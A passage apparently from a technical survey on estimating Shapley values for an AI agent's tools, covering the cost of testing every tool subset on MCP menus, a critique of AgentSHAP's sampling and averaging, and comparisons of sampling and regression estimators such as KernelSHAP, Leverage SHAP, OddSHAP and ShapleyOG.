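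These hardness results assume that the scores are easy to obtain. For a developer with an agent, the scores come from expensive runs and the arithmetic afterwards is easy, so the argument about missing subsets matters more. That argument doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computation. The hardness results matter to someone who hopes to avoid the runs by writing down a simple model of how the tools work together, because even a simple model may have Shapley values that are hard to calculate. They also apply only to exact values in the worst case, so they don't rule out good approximations.

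### How large real menus are

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as those for a code-hosting site or a calendar. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. It has download figures for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, an average of 11 per server.

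An agent connected to one server of average size has 2,048 possible subsets of tools, and testing them all would cost $205 at $0.10 a run. With two such servers, the cost would be $419,000, and with three it would be $859 million.

Some servers are much larger. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software company where agents do everything through MCP tools. The file-sharing service has 11 tools, the project-management service has 52, the code host GitLab has 1,085, and Microsoft's cloud platform Azure has 16,837. With a chat service included, the total is 18,505 tools, and the number of subsets has 5,571 digits. Most other MCP benchmarks have between a few hundred and a thousand tools. ToolRet, a benchmark on which Microsoft tested its tool search, has more than 44,000.

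Providers also allow menus with far too many subsets for a developer to enumerate. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* lists a limit of 128 function declarations per request, and Microsoft allows up to 128 tools per agent in its Foundry Agent Service. A menu of 128 tools has 3.4 × 10^38 subsets.

Providers recommend smaller menus than they allow, because models choose less accurately from long ones. Anthropic says accuracy declines once 30 to 50 tools are loaded, and evaluating every subset of 30 tools would cost $107 million. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and 19 would cost about $52,000. The only affordable figure comes from OpenAI's advice to keep each namespace, a named group of related tools, to fewer than ten functions. Nine would cost $51.

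Tool search reduces the number of tools loaded at once, but which tools it loads depends on what else is in the catalogue. With Anthropic's version, the catalogue can hold 10,000 tools, and each search loads at most five by default. Five tools have only 32 subsets. If the developer removes one of the five, however, the next search may load a sixth tool that does the same job. Testing the 32 subsets with the rest of the catalogue withheld would measure how much each of the five contributes when the agent can use no others. It would miss the substitution and make the removed tool look more important than it is. Testing them with the catalogue in place would show whether the agent can do without the tool, but would give the substitute no credit.

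### Exact enumeration in practice

Published studies of agents that score every subset mostly have very few players. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) scores all eight combinations of three kinds of help for an agent, such as an extra planning step or a packet of information. The component experiment described earlier scored 32 subsets of five components. Two studies with four players show how much work even 16 combinations can take, though both swap parts of the agent for weaker or stronger versions rather than removing tools.

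*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had greatly improved most of these agents, and the paper examines which of their skills accounted for the gain. It divides an agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. Either the trained model or its untrained version writes the text for each role, and both can work in the same run, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible assignments. Each assignment's score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

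Because 16 runs per question are expensive, the researchers cut each of their two question sets to 1,000 questions. Each pair of models still needed 16,000 runs per question set, so the main comparison, with eight pairs and both sets, needed 256,000. At $0.10 per run, that comparison would cost $25,600. The researchers kept the runs short by using small models with at most 7 billion parameters and allowing no more than four searches per question.

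For one of the smallest Qwen models, training raised the score on the first question set from 15.8% to 45.2%, and reasoning received 70% of the credit. Writing better search queries received at most 16% of the credit for any agent in the main comparison. (The paper's summary gives 15%, but its results list 16% for one Llama model.) Chandradevan and colleagues estimate random variation at about one percentage point per score and don't divide credit for gains of less than four points.

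Results for another Llama model show why the intermediate combinations matter. Giving only the reasoning role to the trained model raised the score by 0.1 points, while taking only that role away from the fully trained agent lowered it by 25.7 points, calculated from the paper's interaction terms. The Shapley value was 10.3 points, far from both figures, because reasoning helped this agent mainly when the trained model also decided when to search. Assuming that roles interact only in pairs would also have failed here, since interactions among three or four roles account for 15.3 of the total gain of 31.6 points. The 15.3 figure is uncertain because these terms combine the errors of many scores. For the small Qwen model on the other question set, the same terms came to only −1.7 of 29.7 points. The researchers could not have known for which of the two agents the larger combinations were necessary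 without running them.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design for its benchmark, CapaBench. It divides an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. At first, the small model Llama 3 8B runs all four. The researchers then replace it with the model under test in every possible combination of modules and measure the success rate. There are 16 combinations, including the one with no replacements, and more than 1,500 tasks, such as shopping, booking tickets and proving theorems, so the first model tested takes at least 24,000 runs. Each further model takes about 22,500, because the runs with Llama 3 8B in every module can be reused.

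Replacing a module avoids a difficulty that arises with tools, because an agent with a weak reasoning module can still attempt every task, whereas one with no reasoning module might not work at all. But the resulting values depend on the replacement. If the default model were nearly as good as the one under test, every module would have a value close to zero, however necessary it was to the agent. Withholding a tool measures the difference between having it and not having it, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to put on the menu.

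## AgentSHAP, a Shapley method for agent tools

AgentSHAP estimates the Shapley values of an agent's tools from a sample of tool subsets. Horovicz, who published it in December 2025, describes it as the first method for explaining which tools an agent's answer depended on. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it also works with commercial models whose internals the developer can't see.

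AgentSHAP is based on *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which treats the words of a prompt as the players. TokenSHAP deletes some of the words, runs the model again, and measures how far the new response is from the response to the full prompt. AgentSHAP does the same with tools, and Horovicz distributes it in the same code library.

### The algorithm

AgentSHAP analyses one request at a time. For a menu of n tools, it works as follows:

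1. Run the agent with the full menu and keep its answer as the baseline.
2. Run the agent n more times, leaving out a different tool each time.
3. Choose a sampling ratio ρ between 0 and 1. From the other 2^n − n − 1 subsets, draw a share ρ at random and run the agent with each.
4. Score each answer by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the baseline's, which is 1 when the two point the same way.
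5. Combine the scores into one value per tool with the Shapley formula.

The full menu scores exactly 1 because its answer is the baseline. Step 2 gives every tool a leave-one-out score, and step 3 is meant to capture interactions between tools. With ρ = 1, the method becomes exact enumeration.

AgentSHAP takes 1 + n + ρ(2^n − n − 1) runs for n tools. With eight tools and ρ = 0.5, that is 132 runs, which Horovicz rounds to 130. Exact enumeration would take 256.

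Horovicz lists three limitations. AgentSHAP doesn't separately measure what two tools achieve together, it covers a single request rather than a longer conversation, and it doesn't account for the order in which the agent called its tools.

### The experiments

Horovicz tested the method on requests from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools and annotated answers. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The eight tools were a calculator, a stock price lookup, Wikipedia search, translation, and tools for alarms, reminders, music and hotel bookings. The requests were about arithmetic, share prices and general knowledge. Horovicz used a sampling ratio of 0.5 and ran each experiment three times.

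| Experiment | Tools on the menu | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis of nine prompts | 3 | Mean cosine similarity of 0.945 between the repeated sets of values; the expected tool always came first |
| Remove the tool with the highest or lowest value | Not stated | Similarity to the original answer fell by 0.67 or 0.05 |
| Add four irrelevant tools to three core tools | 7 | Mean value of 0.53 for the expected tool and 0.07 for the irrelevant ones; the expected tool came first for 6 of 7 prompts (86%) |
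| Compare three subjects | 6 | Calculator 0.45 on maths, stock lookup 0.55 on finance, Wikipedia 0.57 on general knowledge; the expected tool came first 86% of the time |

AgentSHAP identified the obvious tool for six of seven simple requests, far better than the one in seven expected by chance. With so few prompts, though, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to almost 100%.

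But these requests are easy cases, because each has one expected tool. Leave-one-out scores should find that tool too, and for eight tools they take nine runs instead of 132. The two methods should differ most when tools can replace each other, like the web search and encyclopedia in the earlier example, but no experiment was designed to test this. Horovicz also doesn't compare the estimates with exact Shapley values, which for eight tools would have taken only about twice as many runs as the estimates.

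The consistency result is weak evidence about large menus. Three tools have eight subsets, and the formula gives six runs: the baseline, the three leave-one-out runs and two of the remaining four subsets. At least four of the six runs therefore use the same subsets in every repetition. On a large menu with a small ρ, two repetitions might share few subsets beyond the leave-one-out ones.

Cosine similarity can also stay high when a tool's value changes substantially. For the request "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator's value varied between 0.74 and 0.98. If the values summed to 1 and the other two tools split the rest equally, the cosine similarity between those two sets of values would still be 0.97. Consistent results also don't show that a method is correct.

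The removal test is close to circular. It measures how much the answer's similarity to the original falls when one tool is missing, which is the leave-one-out score that AgentSHAP already measured in step 2 and used to calculate the tool's value. A separate measure, such as whether the answer was still correct, would have been more informative. The drop of 0.05 for the lowest-valued tool may also reflect only a change of wording, since two runs with the same menu rarely produce identical text. Horovicz doesn't report how similar such runs are.

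It's also unclear what a value like 0.98 means. By the efficiency axiom, exact values add up to 1 minus the score of the empty menu. If no tool had a negative value, a calculator value of 0.98 would mean that the answer without tools had almost nothing in common with the baseline. That is hard to believe when the answer is 33, which GPT-4o-mini can work out by itself. The values are more likely shares of a total, since TokenSHAP also rescales its results. In that case, a tool can get 0.98 even if it barely changes the answer, as long as the other tools change it even less.

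### A fixed share of an exponential number

When the sampled share of subsets is fixed, the number of runs still doubles with each added tool. Horovicz writes that sampling reduces the runs from 2^n to a practical number, which is true for eight tools. With twenty tools, sampling half of the subsets (ρ = 0.5) takes about 524,000 runs, about as many as testing every subset of nineteen tools, and would cost $52,000 at $0.10 per run.

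A developer can lower ρ as the menu grows. Keeping a 20-tool analysis to 1,000 runs requires a ρ of about 0.001. A version of the TokenSHAP code adapted for financial news caps the number of subsets at 1,000 by default. AgentSHAP's published algorithm has no such cap, but one would be easy to add.

Horovicz says that lower sampling ratios still give useful estimates, but the evidence from prompts is less encouraging. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared estimates at different ratios with the values from all subsets. At a ratio of 0.1, the results were much like those from leave-one-out subsets alone, and at 0.2 the extra subsets could add noise without much gain. Accuracy improved clearly only from 0.4 upwards. If the same held for tools, a 20-tool menu would need 419,000 runs before random sampling was worth adding to leave-one-out.

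*Agents that Matter* (2026) reports actual costs, though its players are cooperating agents, not tools. On the PlanCraft benchmark, scoring every subset of agents cost $705 and leave-one-out cost $213. On the WorkBench benchmark, they cost $145 and $44. One would expect this ratio of about three to one with four or so agents, and it would be much larger for a typical tool menu.

### What the sampled scores estimate

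The Shapley formula uses pairs of subsets that differ by one tool. To calculate what web search adds to the calculator, a developer needs the scores of both {W, C} and {C}, but a random sample will often contain only one of them. Horovicz's algorithm updates the "marginal contributions for each tool", but the paper doesn't explain what happens when one subset in a pair is missing.

One option is to use only complete pairs. With eight tools and ρ = 0.5, about 34 of the 128 pairs for each tool would be complete. The number falls with the square of ρ, because both halves have to be in the sample. With 20 tools and 1,000 equally likely subsets, each tool would average 1.5 complete pairs out of 524,288. One is always the leave-one-out pair, so the result would be little more than a leave-one-out score.

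In TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't use pairs. They take the average score of the sampled subsets that include a word, subtract the average score of those that don't, and rescale the result to get the word's value. The adapted TokenSHAP code does the same. If AgentSHAP inherits this calculation, it doesn't estimate the Shapley value, even with a large sample.

To see why, suppose that the sample contains all 2^n subsets. Half of them include tool i and half don't. Matching each subset S that lacks i with S ∪ {i}, the difference between the two averages is

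$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

This is the Banzhaf value, which *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) describes as a popular alternative to the Shapley value. It gives every subset the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. With ten tools, the leave-one-out score has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley value and 1/512 in the Banzhaf value.

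TokenSHAP's mistake is to subtract one plain average from another without weighting the scores. The Shapley formula also splits into two averages, one of v(S ∪ {i}) and one of v(S), and it would work with unpaired subsets if each score were weighted correctly for the size of its subset.

Those averages also depend on which subsets they include. A public copy of TokenSHAP's base code, which predates AgentSHAP, never draws the empty set and leaves the full set out of the averages. It also counts the leave-one-out subsets toward the sampling ratio. With three tools and ρ = 0.5, it therefore uses three subsets, all of them leave-one-out. If AgentSHAP followed this rule, its consistency test used no random subsets, and any variation came from the model.

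The differences are easy to see with the earlier agent that has web search (W), an encyclopedia (K) and a calculator (C):

| Calculation | W | K | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.333 | 0.800 |
| Average with minus average without, all 8 subsets (Banzhaf value) | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.925 |
| The same without the empty and full menus | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.233 | 0.433 |
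| The same with only the 3 leave-one-out subsets | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |

The calculator ranks first in all four calculations. But the Banzhaf values add up to more than the agent's gain of 0.80, and two useful tools have negative values in the last row. With the six runs of the published algorithm and TokenSHAP's averages, the calculator's value would range from 0.233 to 0.600, depending on which two extra subsets were in the sample.

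The base code has another problem on large menus. It picks a subset size uniformly at random, then picks a subset of that size. Larger subsets are more likely to include any given tool, so subsets that include the tool also tend to contain more of the other tools. With 20 tools and 1,000 subsets, those that include a given tool have about 11.8 other tools on average, compared with about 7.5 for those that lack it.

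Suppose that only one of the 20 tools matters and the score is 1 with it and 0 without it. A useless tool should get zero. But the important tool is present in 62% of the subsets that include the useless one and in only 39% of those that lack it, so the useless tool gets about 0.23. This violates the null player axiom, and running more of the same kind of sample wouldn't fix it until the sample covered much of the menu's subsets. The adapted TokenSHAP code then rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. That would hide most of the error in this example, but it would also make it impossible to tell a harmful tool from a merely useless one. (AgentSHAP must rescale differently, since its highest values are below 1.)

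Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, show one way to avoid these problems when valuing the steps of a skill document. They use only pairs of subsets that differ by one step, average each step's contributions within each subset size, and then average across sizes. To get enough pairs, they favour new subsets that differ by one step from many already scored. The method is designed to estimate the Shapley value, though they acknowledge that its estimates are still biased when the budget is small.

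### When the baseline answer is wrong

AgentSHAP can give a tool a high value for causing a mistake in the baseline answer, as with the faulty calculator described earlier. This matters more when the agent performs badly with the full menu. In the five-component experiment in *More Is Not Always Better*, the complete agent got 76% of the mathematics questions wrong, but AgentSHAP would give it a perfect score of 1 on every question.

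A later paper, *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on how much harm this does. Its method also scores tools by the agent's own answer, but without running the agent again for each subset. It deletes one tool's output from a recorded run and calculates how much less probable the recorded answer becomes. A tool's score is the average drop over requests of the same type. With n tools, the model reads each recorded run up to n + 1 times and doesn't write any new answers. Unlike AgentSHAP, the method requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text.

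In one batch of four requests, two of the recorded answers were wrong. On those two requests, the three tools the task required scored between 2.2 and 3.6, at least as high as on most correctly answered requests. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the tools twice for one Qwen model, once using only its correct answers and once using only its wrong ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The agent evidently relied on much the same tools whether it succeeded or failed. Wrong baseline answers may therefore matter little when choosing a menu for a whole type of task, but they remain a serious problem for a developer who wants to know which tool caused a particular mistake.

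Comparing whole answers may be a bigger weakness. The same researchers tried two versions of their score on 65 questions that required reading numbers from images and calculating with them. The version that used only the numbers in the answer selected a calculator and a text reader, which together got 16.9% of the questions right. The version that used the whole answer selected a pair that got 7.7% right. The difference is only about six questions, so it could be partly chance. But AgentSHAP's embeddings also represent the whole answer, and two sentences that differ in a single digit will probably have similar embeddings even though only one is correct.

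### Using the values to choose tools

No one appears to have published an independent replication of AgentSHAP's experiments, and the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues doesn't include it. Their work is still relevant to one of the uses Horovicz proposes, automatically removing unnecessary tools.

On a synthetic benchmark, they calculated exact Shapley values for seven tools and kept only those with positive values. Scoring by the probability of the agent's own answer left four tools and gave 37.0% accuracy. Scoring by correctness left five tools and gave 36.0%. Keeping all seven gave 79.5%, and the best subset in hindsight gave 87.0%. The two sets of Shapley values had a correlation of 0.95, so the choice of score wasn't the main problem.

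They attribute the failure to averaging over subsets, which penalises a tool whose partners are often missing. For instance, a currency converter might distract the model when there is no tool to look up prices. If it lowers accuracy by 2 points in subsets that make up three quarters of the Shapley weight and raises it by 5 points in the rest, its Shapley value is −0.25 points. A developer who deleted it from the full menu would lose the 5 points. In this case the leave-one-out score is a better guide, and the researchers base their own method on it. For all eight models they tested on the benchmark, that method improved on the full 15-tool menu by 3.8 to 25.0 percentage points, while keeping an average of three to seven tools. They used correct answers to decide how many tools to keep, but not to rank them.

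A high value also doesn't prove that a tool is the right one for the job. Khoeurn and colleagues gave their database tables and columns meaningless names so that the agent could no longer guess them. Without the tool that translates questions into database code, the agent with Gemini succeeded on 76.8% of tasks under the original names but only 22.2% under the new ones. The translator therefore looked indispensable, and AgentSHAP would probably give such a tool a high value. Yet a simple lookup that only listed the names did better than the translator in all eight settings, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Analyzing the original menu could not have revealed this, because the lookup wasn't on it.

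## Estimating Shapley values from a sample of subsets

AgentSHAP runs a fixed share of the subsets, so the number of runs still doubles with each added tool. Other sampling methods let the developer set the number of runs directly. They differ in which subsets they run and in how they estimate Shapley values from the scores.

### Random orders

The Shapley value is an average over all n! orders, so the simplest estimate is an average over a random sample of them. Mann and Shapley used this approach in 1960 for voting games based on the US electoral college, according to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021). *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues with extending it to all cooperative games in 2009. For a menu of n tools, it works as follows:

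1. Run the agent with the empty menu and with the full menu, and store both scores. Every order starts and ends with these two subsets.
2. Draw an order at random.
3. Add the tools one at a time in that order and run the agent after each addition. This takes n − 1 new runs, because the last addition completes the full menu.
4. Subtract each score from the next one. The difference is the marginal contribution of the tool just added, so one order gives one contribution for every tool.
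5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for m orders and average each tool's contributions.

The total is m(n − 1) + 2 runs. Most scores are used twice, as the "after" score for one tool and the "before" score for the next.

In the earlier example with web search (W), an encyclopedia (K) and a calculator (C), the order C, W, K takes two new runs, {C} and {C, W}. A single order gives a poor estimate. This one gives the calculator a value of 0, although its true value is 0.333. The contributions along any order add up to the full gain, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. The typical error falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of sampled orders.

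### How many orders the worst case requires

Suppose that the score lies between 0 and 1 and has no random noise. A marginal contribution then lies between −1 and 1, so its range r is 2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of m independent draws is far from the true mean. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, applied it to a single player. For one tool, the probability of an error of at least ε is

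$$P\left(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)=2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

The probability that at least one of n tools has such an error is at most n times as large. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) takes this step for training data, and it works for tools too. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for m gives

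$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which means a 95% chance that every tool's estimate is within 0.1 of its exact value.

| Tools | Orders | Runs | Runs for exact enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,154 | 8,080 | 256 |
| 14 | 1,266 | 16,460 | 16,384 |
| 15 | 1,280 | 17,922 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 1,337 | 25,405 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1,476 | 57,566 | 1.1 trillion |

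Sampling is cheaper than exact enumeration only when there are 15 or more tools. With eight tools, sampling would take 8,080 runs and keep repeating the same 256 subsets. With twenty tools, at $0.10 a run, sampling would cost about $2,540 and enumeration about $105,000.

The crossover depends heavily on ε. For an error of 0.01, twenty tools would need about 2.5 million runs, more than twice as many as exact enumeration. An error of 0.1 is large for a menu of this size, because twenty tools that share a total gain of at most 1 have an average value of at most 0.05.

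If no tool ever lowers the score, the range is 1 instead of 2, and the number of orders falls to a quarter. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives this version of the formula for such games. Twenty tools would need 6,367 runs. But tools can distract an agent and lower its score, so a developer usually can't rely on this version.

Noise doesn't increase the number of orders needed. When each run either passes or fails, the difference between two runs is still between −1 and 1, so the same bound holds. But the developer has to run every menu again for each order, including the empty and full menus, which brings the total for twenty tools to 28,077 runs.

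### Why errors are often smaller in practice

Hoeffding's bound has to cover a tool whose contribution is −1 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half. Real tools vary much less. Maleki and colleagues also derive a bound from the variance σ² of a player's marginal contributions:

$$m\ge\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

In the three-tool example, web search adds 0, 0.30 or 0.80 depending on the order, with a variance of 0.082. Estimating its value to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 738 orders under Hoeffding's bound and 165 under the variance bound. Under the usual normal approximation, 32 would be enough. Maleki and colleagues warn that this approximation becomes exact only as the number of orders goes to infinity, and that its error for a finite sample is unknown. The developer also has to estimate the variance from the sample.

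Large menus tend to reduce the variance further. If an agent fails a pass/fail task with no tools and passes it with all of them, and no tool ever does harm, then exactly one tool turns failure into success in each order. A tool with a value of 0.05 does so in one order out of twenty, which gives a variance of 0.0475, compared with a worst case of 1.

In experiments, too, far fewer orders can be enough. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the inputs that a robot's control model receives at different stages of a task. It tests its sampling method on noisy artificial games, with and without interactions, that are small enough to enumerate. With 128 orders, the mean error was below 0.03. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the twenty players are the actions of four LLM agents at each of five time steps. With 1,000 samples, the cosine similarity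 between estimated and exact values was typically above 0.99. As in AgentSHAP's consistency test, however, this measure can hide a large error in one value.

Li and colleagues used random orders with real agents to value the units of skill documents. They scored all the subsets along an order on the same eight tasks, so a hard task lowers both scores in a comparison and most of its effect cancels out. Each new order gets a new set of eight tasks. They also removed units in two different ways, which doubles the number of runs. For 50 units and ten orders, using all 40 tasks every time would take 40,800 runs, while using eight tasks per order would take 8,160.

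Their experiments used only 12 orders for skills with 16 to 49 units. In the spreadsheet skill, 49 units share a gain of about 0.48, an average of about 0.01 each. If one run on one task passes instead of failing, a unit's estimate changes by 1/(12 × 8), also about 0.01. Twelve orders are therefore enough to find the few units that matter most, but not to rank the rest reliably.

### Stratified and paired sampling

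With random orders, how often each tool comes early or late depends on chance. Stratified sampling removes some of this randomness. Maleki and colleagues group a player's marginal contributions by the number of players already present, average within each group, and then average the groups with equal weight. This works best when a tool's contribution depends mainly on how many other tools are present, not on which ones. The calculator in the example adds nothing to an empty menu and 0.50 to every other subset, so one contribution from each group gives its exact value. Web search benefits less because, with one other tool present, it adds 0.80 if that tool is the calculator and nothing if it is the encyclopedia.

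A simple way to balance the positions is to use an order and all its rotations, such as W, K, C; K, C, W; and C, W, K. Each tool then takes each position once. These three orders give the exact value for the calculator, 0.333, but they give 0.367 for web search and 0.100 for the encyclopedia, whose exact values are both 0.233. With twenty tools, a full set of rotations takes 382 runs.

Paired sampling combines each order with its reverse, or each subset with its complement, which contains all the tools that the subset lacks. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) recommended it because it made estimates converge much faster. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Any score is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

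$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\left[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\right],\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\tfrac12\left[v(S)+v(N\setminus S)\right]$$

The even part is the same for a subset and its complement, and it has no effect on the Shapley values. For a subset S that excludes tool i, let T contain all the tools outside S except i. Adding i to S gives the complement of T, and adding i to T gives the complement of S. So if adding i to S raises the even part by some amount, adding i to T lowers it by the same amount. The two changes cancel because S and T have the same weight in the Shapley formula. Pairing makes them cancel in the sample too, whereas without it the even part adds random error.

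When tools interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. The joint effect of two tools goes to whichever comes second, so averaging over both orders gives each tool half. For twenty tools this takes 40 runs, compared with the 211 scores needed to measure every pair's effect separately. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Mayer and Wüthrich that paired subsets have the same property in KernelSHAP, the regression method described below. Interactions among three tools make the result inexact. In the example, the order W, K, C and its reverse give W 0.15, K 0.40 and C 0.25.

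Pairing also has a drawback, because half of the runs are no longer chosen independently. *Improving KernelSHAP* guarantees an advantage for the same number of runs only when the scores meet a certain condition. But when Fumagalli and colleagues compared paired and unpaired sampling with 10,000 evaluations, paired sampling was more accurate on every dataset.

### KernelSHAP and its successors

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates all the values at once by regression. It fits a formula in which each tool adds a fixed amount to the score:

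$$v(S)\approx v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i,\qquad \sum_{i\in N}\beta_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

The fit minimises the squared errors over the other subsets, and a subset of s tools has the weight

$$\frac{1}{s(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}$$

With the scores of all the subsets, the fitted amounts β are exactly the Shapley values, no matter how strongly the tools interact.

This is true even when the formula predicts the scores badly. In the three-tool example, the fitted amounts are 0.233, 0.233 and 0.333. The formula predicts a score of 0.433 for the calculator alone, but the real score is 0.10. For web search and the calculator together, it predicts 0.667 instead of 0.90. These errors balance so that the fitted amount for each tool still equals its Shapley value.

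KernelSHAP fits the same formula to a sample of subsets. Every run provides information about every tool, so the developer doesn't need pairs of subsets that differ by one tool. If the tools' effects add up, the method needs about as many runs as there are tools. Interactions between tools act like random error in the fit, so stronger interactions require more runs.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduced an improved version, Leverage SHAP. Like TokenSHAP's base code, it picks the size of a subset at random before picking the subset. With this sampling method, the number of scores needed for a nearly optimal fit grows almost in proportion to the number of players. A regression also accounts for which other tools were present, so it would correctly give zero to the useless tool that got 0.23 from TokenSHAP's plain averages.

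*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) changes KernelSHAP so that it never draws the same subset twice. The modified version is about as accurate as the one already in shapr, a standard software package.

Other recent methods fit a more flexible model to the scores and then calculate the model's Shapley values. Regression MSR uses decision trees and adds a correction for their errors. OddSHAP (Fumagalli and colleagues) adds interaction terms to the regression, but only those that belong to the odd part of the score, and uses decision trees to select the ones likely to matter. This requires more than ten scores per player, or more than 200 for twenty tools. With fewer, OddSHAP uses the trees alone.

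All these methods decide how to draw subsets before seeing any scores. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, instead use the scores so far to choose each subset. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested subset and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then test the subset they expect to reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values most. They designed the method for scores that take a lot of resources to compute and tested it with at most 512 evaluations. It had the best overall accuracy on their 15 games, which had between 8 and 101 players.

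However, calculating which subsets to evaluate is slow. One analysis with 2,048 evaluations took up to 23 hours, not counting the evaluations themselves. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) sped this up by a factor of 233 to 1,634, with about the same accuracy, by choosing subsets in complementary pairs and updating the model's settings less often.

### Accuracy with the same number of runs

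ShapleyOG also contains the most recent comparison at equal budgets, published in November 2026. It covers seven methods and 15 games with 13 to 111 players. The players are the inputs of a machine learning model, such as the facts about a customer that the model uses to make a prediction. The table shows typical errors, which are the square roots of the paper's squared errors, for the two games closest in size to a 20-tool menu. They are given as percentages of the overall size of the exact values. The table omits SVARM, which was the least accurate method in all four columns.

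| Method | 19 players, 256 scores | 19 players, 1,024 scores | 20 players, 256 scores | 20 players, 1,024 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 26% | 14% | 15% | 7% |
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 24% | 11% | 13% | 6% |
| Leverage SHAP, paired | 13% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Regression MSR | 14% | 4% | 15% | 5% |
| OddSHAP | 12% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| ShapleyOG | 6% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

In both games, Leverage SHAP was about as accurate with 256 scores as random orders were with 1,024. Switching methods could therefore cut a developer's runs by about three quarters. ShapleyOG had the best average rank at every budget, but OddSHAP was slightly more accurate with 1,024 scores in the 20-player game.

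These results may not fully apply to agents, because the scores in these games have almost no noise. Twelve orders of twenty tools take 252 fresh runs. If each run passes about half the time, noise alone gives every tool's estimate a standard error of 0.20, while the average value of a tool is 0.05 when the total gain is 1. Regression handles noise better. If each tool is in half of 252 subsets and the effects simply add up, the standard error is about 0.06, because the estimate compares 126 runs with the tool to 126 without it. This is still larger than the average value, and choosing better subsets can't remove the noise. ShapleyOG's settings are also meant for nearly exact scores, so a developer would have to change them for single pass/fail runs.

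Choosing subsets one pair at a time would be slow for agents, whose runs take minutes. With twenty tools and 1,024 runs, ShapleyOG starts with 42 fixed subsets and then chooses 491 pairs. At 8.1 minutes per run, those pairs would take 66 hours one after another. However, the scores affect its choices only when it updates the model's settings, which happens at the start and whenever the number of scores reaches a power of two. A developer could therefore choose all the pairs up to the next update in advance and run them together. The 1,024 runs would then form six batches and take about 50 minutes with enough machines.

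### Large menus with few important interactions

With 100 tools there are 161,700 groups of three, so a developer can't include every interaction in a regression. Sparse-interaction methods assume that only a few interactions matter and try to find them. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven methods using about 100 scores per player. FourierSHAP, which relies entirely on a sparse model, had the worst average rank. OddSHAP, which uses the sparse method ProxySPEX only to choose which interactions to add to its regression, had the best. In their largest game, with 101 players and 11,126 scores, the mean squared error was 0.13 for OddSHAP, 0.75 for Leverage SHAP, 2.7 for random orders and 190 for FourierSHAP.

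One method in the comparison makes a stronger assumption, that no interaction involves five or more players. On most of the games based on decision trees, it beat the flexible methods with equal budgets, and on one of them it was more accurate than OddSHAP. On the two games based on neural networks, it was less accurate than random orders. The researchers confirmed that interactions of five or more players were still important in those two games. None of the games involves an agent choosing tools, so it isn't known which kind a large tool menu would resemble.

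### SkillShapley

In SkillShapley, which Liu and colleagues developed for expensive agent runs, the players are the steps of a skill document. To score a subset of steps, they delete the others, leave the subset in its original order, and run the agent on three tasks. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The method stores every score and is designed to get as many marginal contributions as possible from each new one. It begins by scoring the anchor subsets: no steps, all steps, each step alone, and each subset that leaves out one step. A ten-step skill has 22 of these. Their scores give each step's contribution when it is added to the empty skill and when it is added to the otherwise complete skill.

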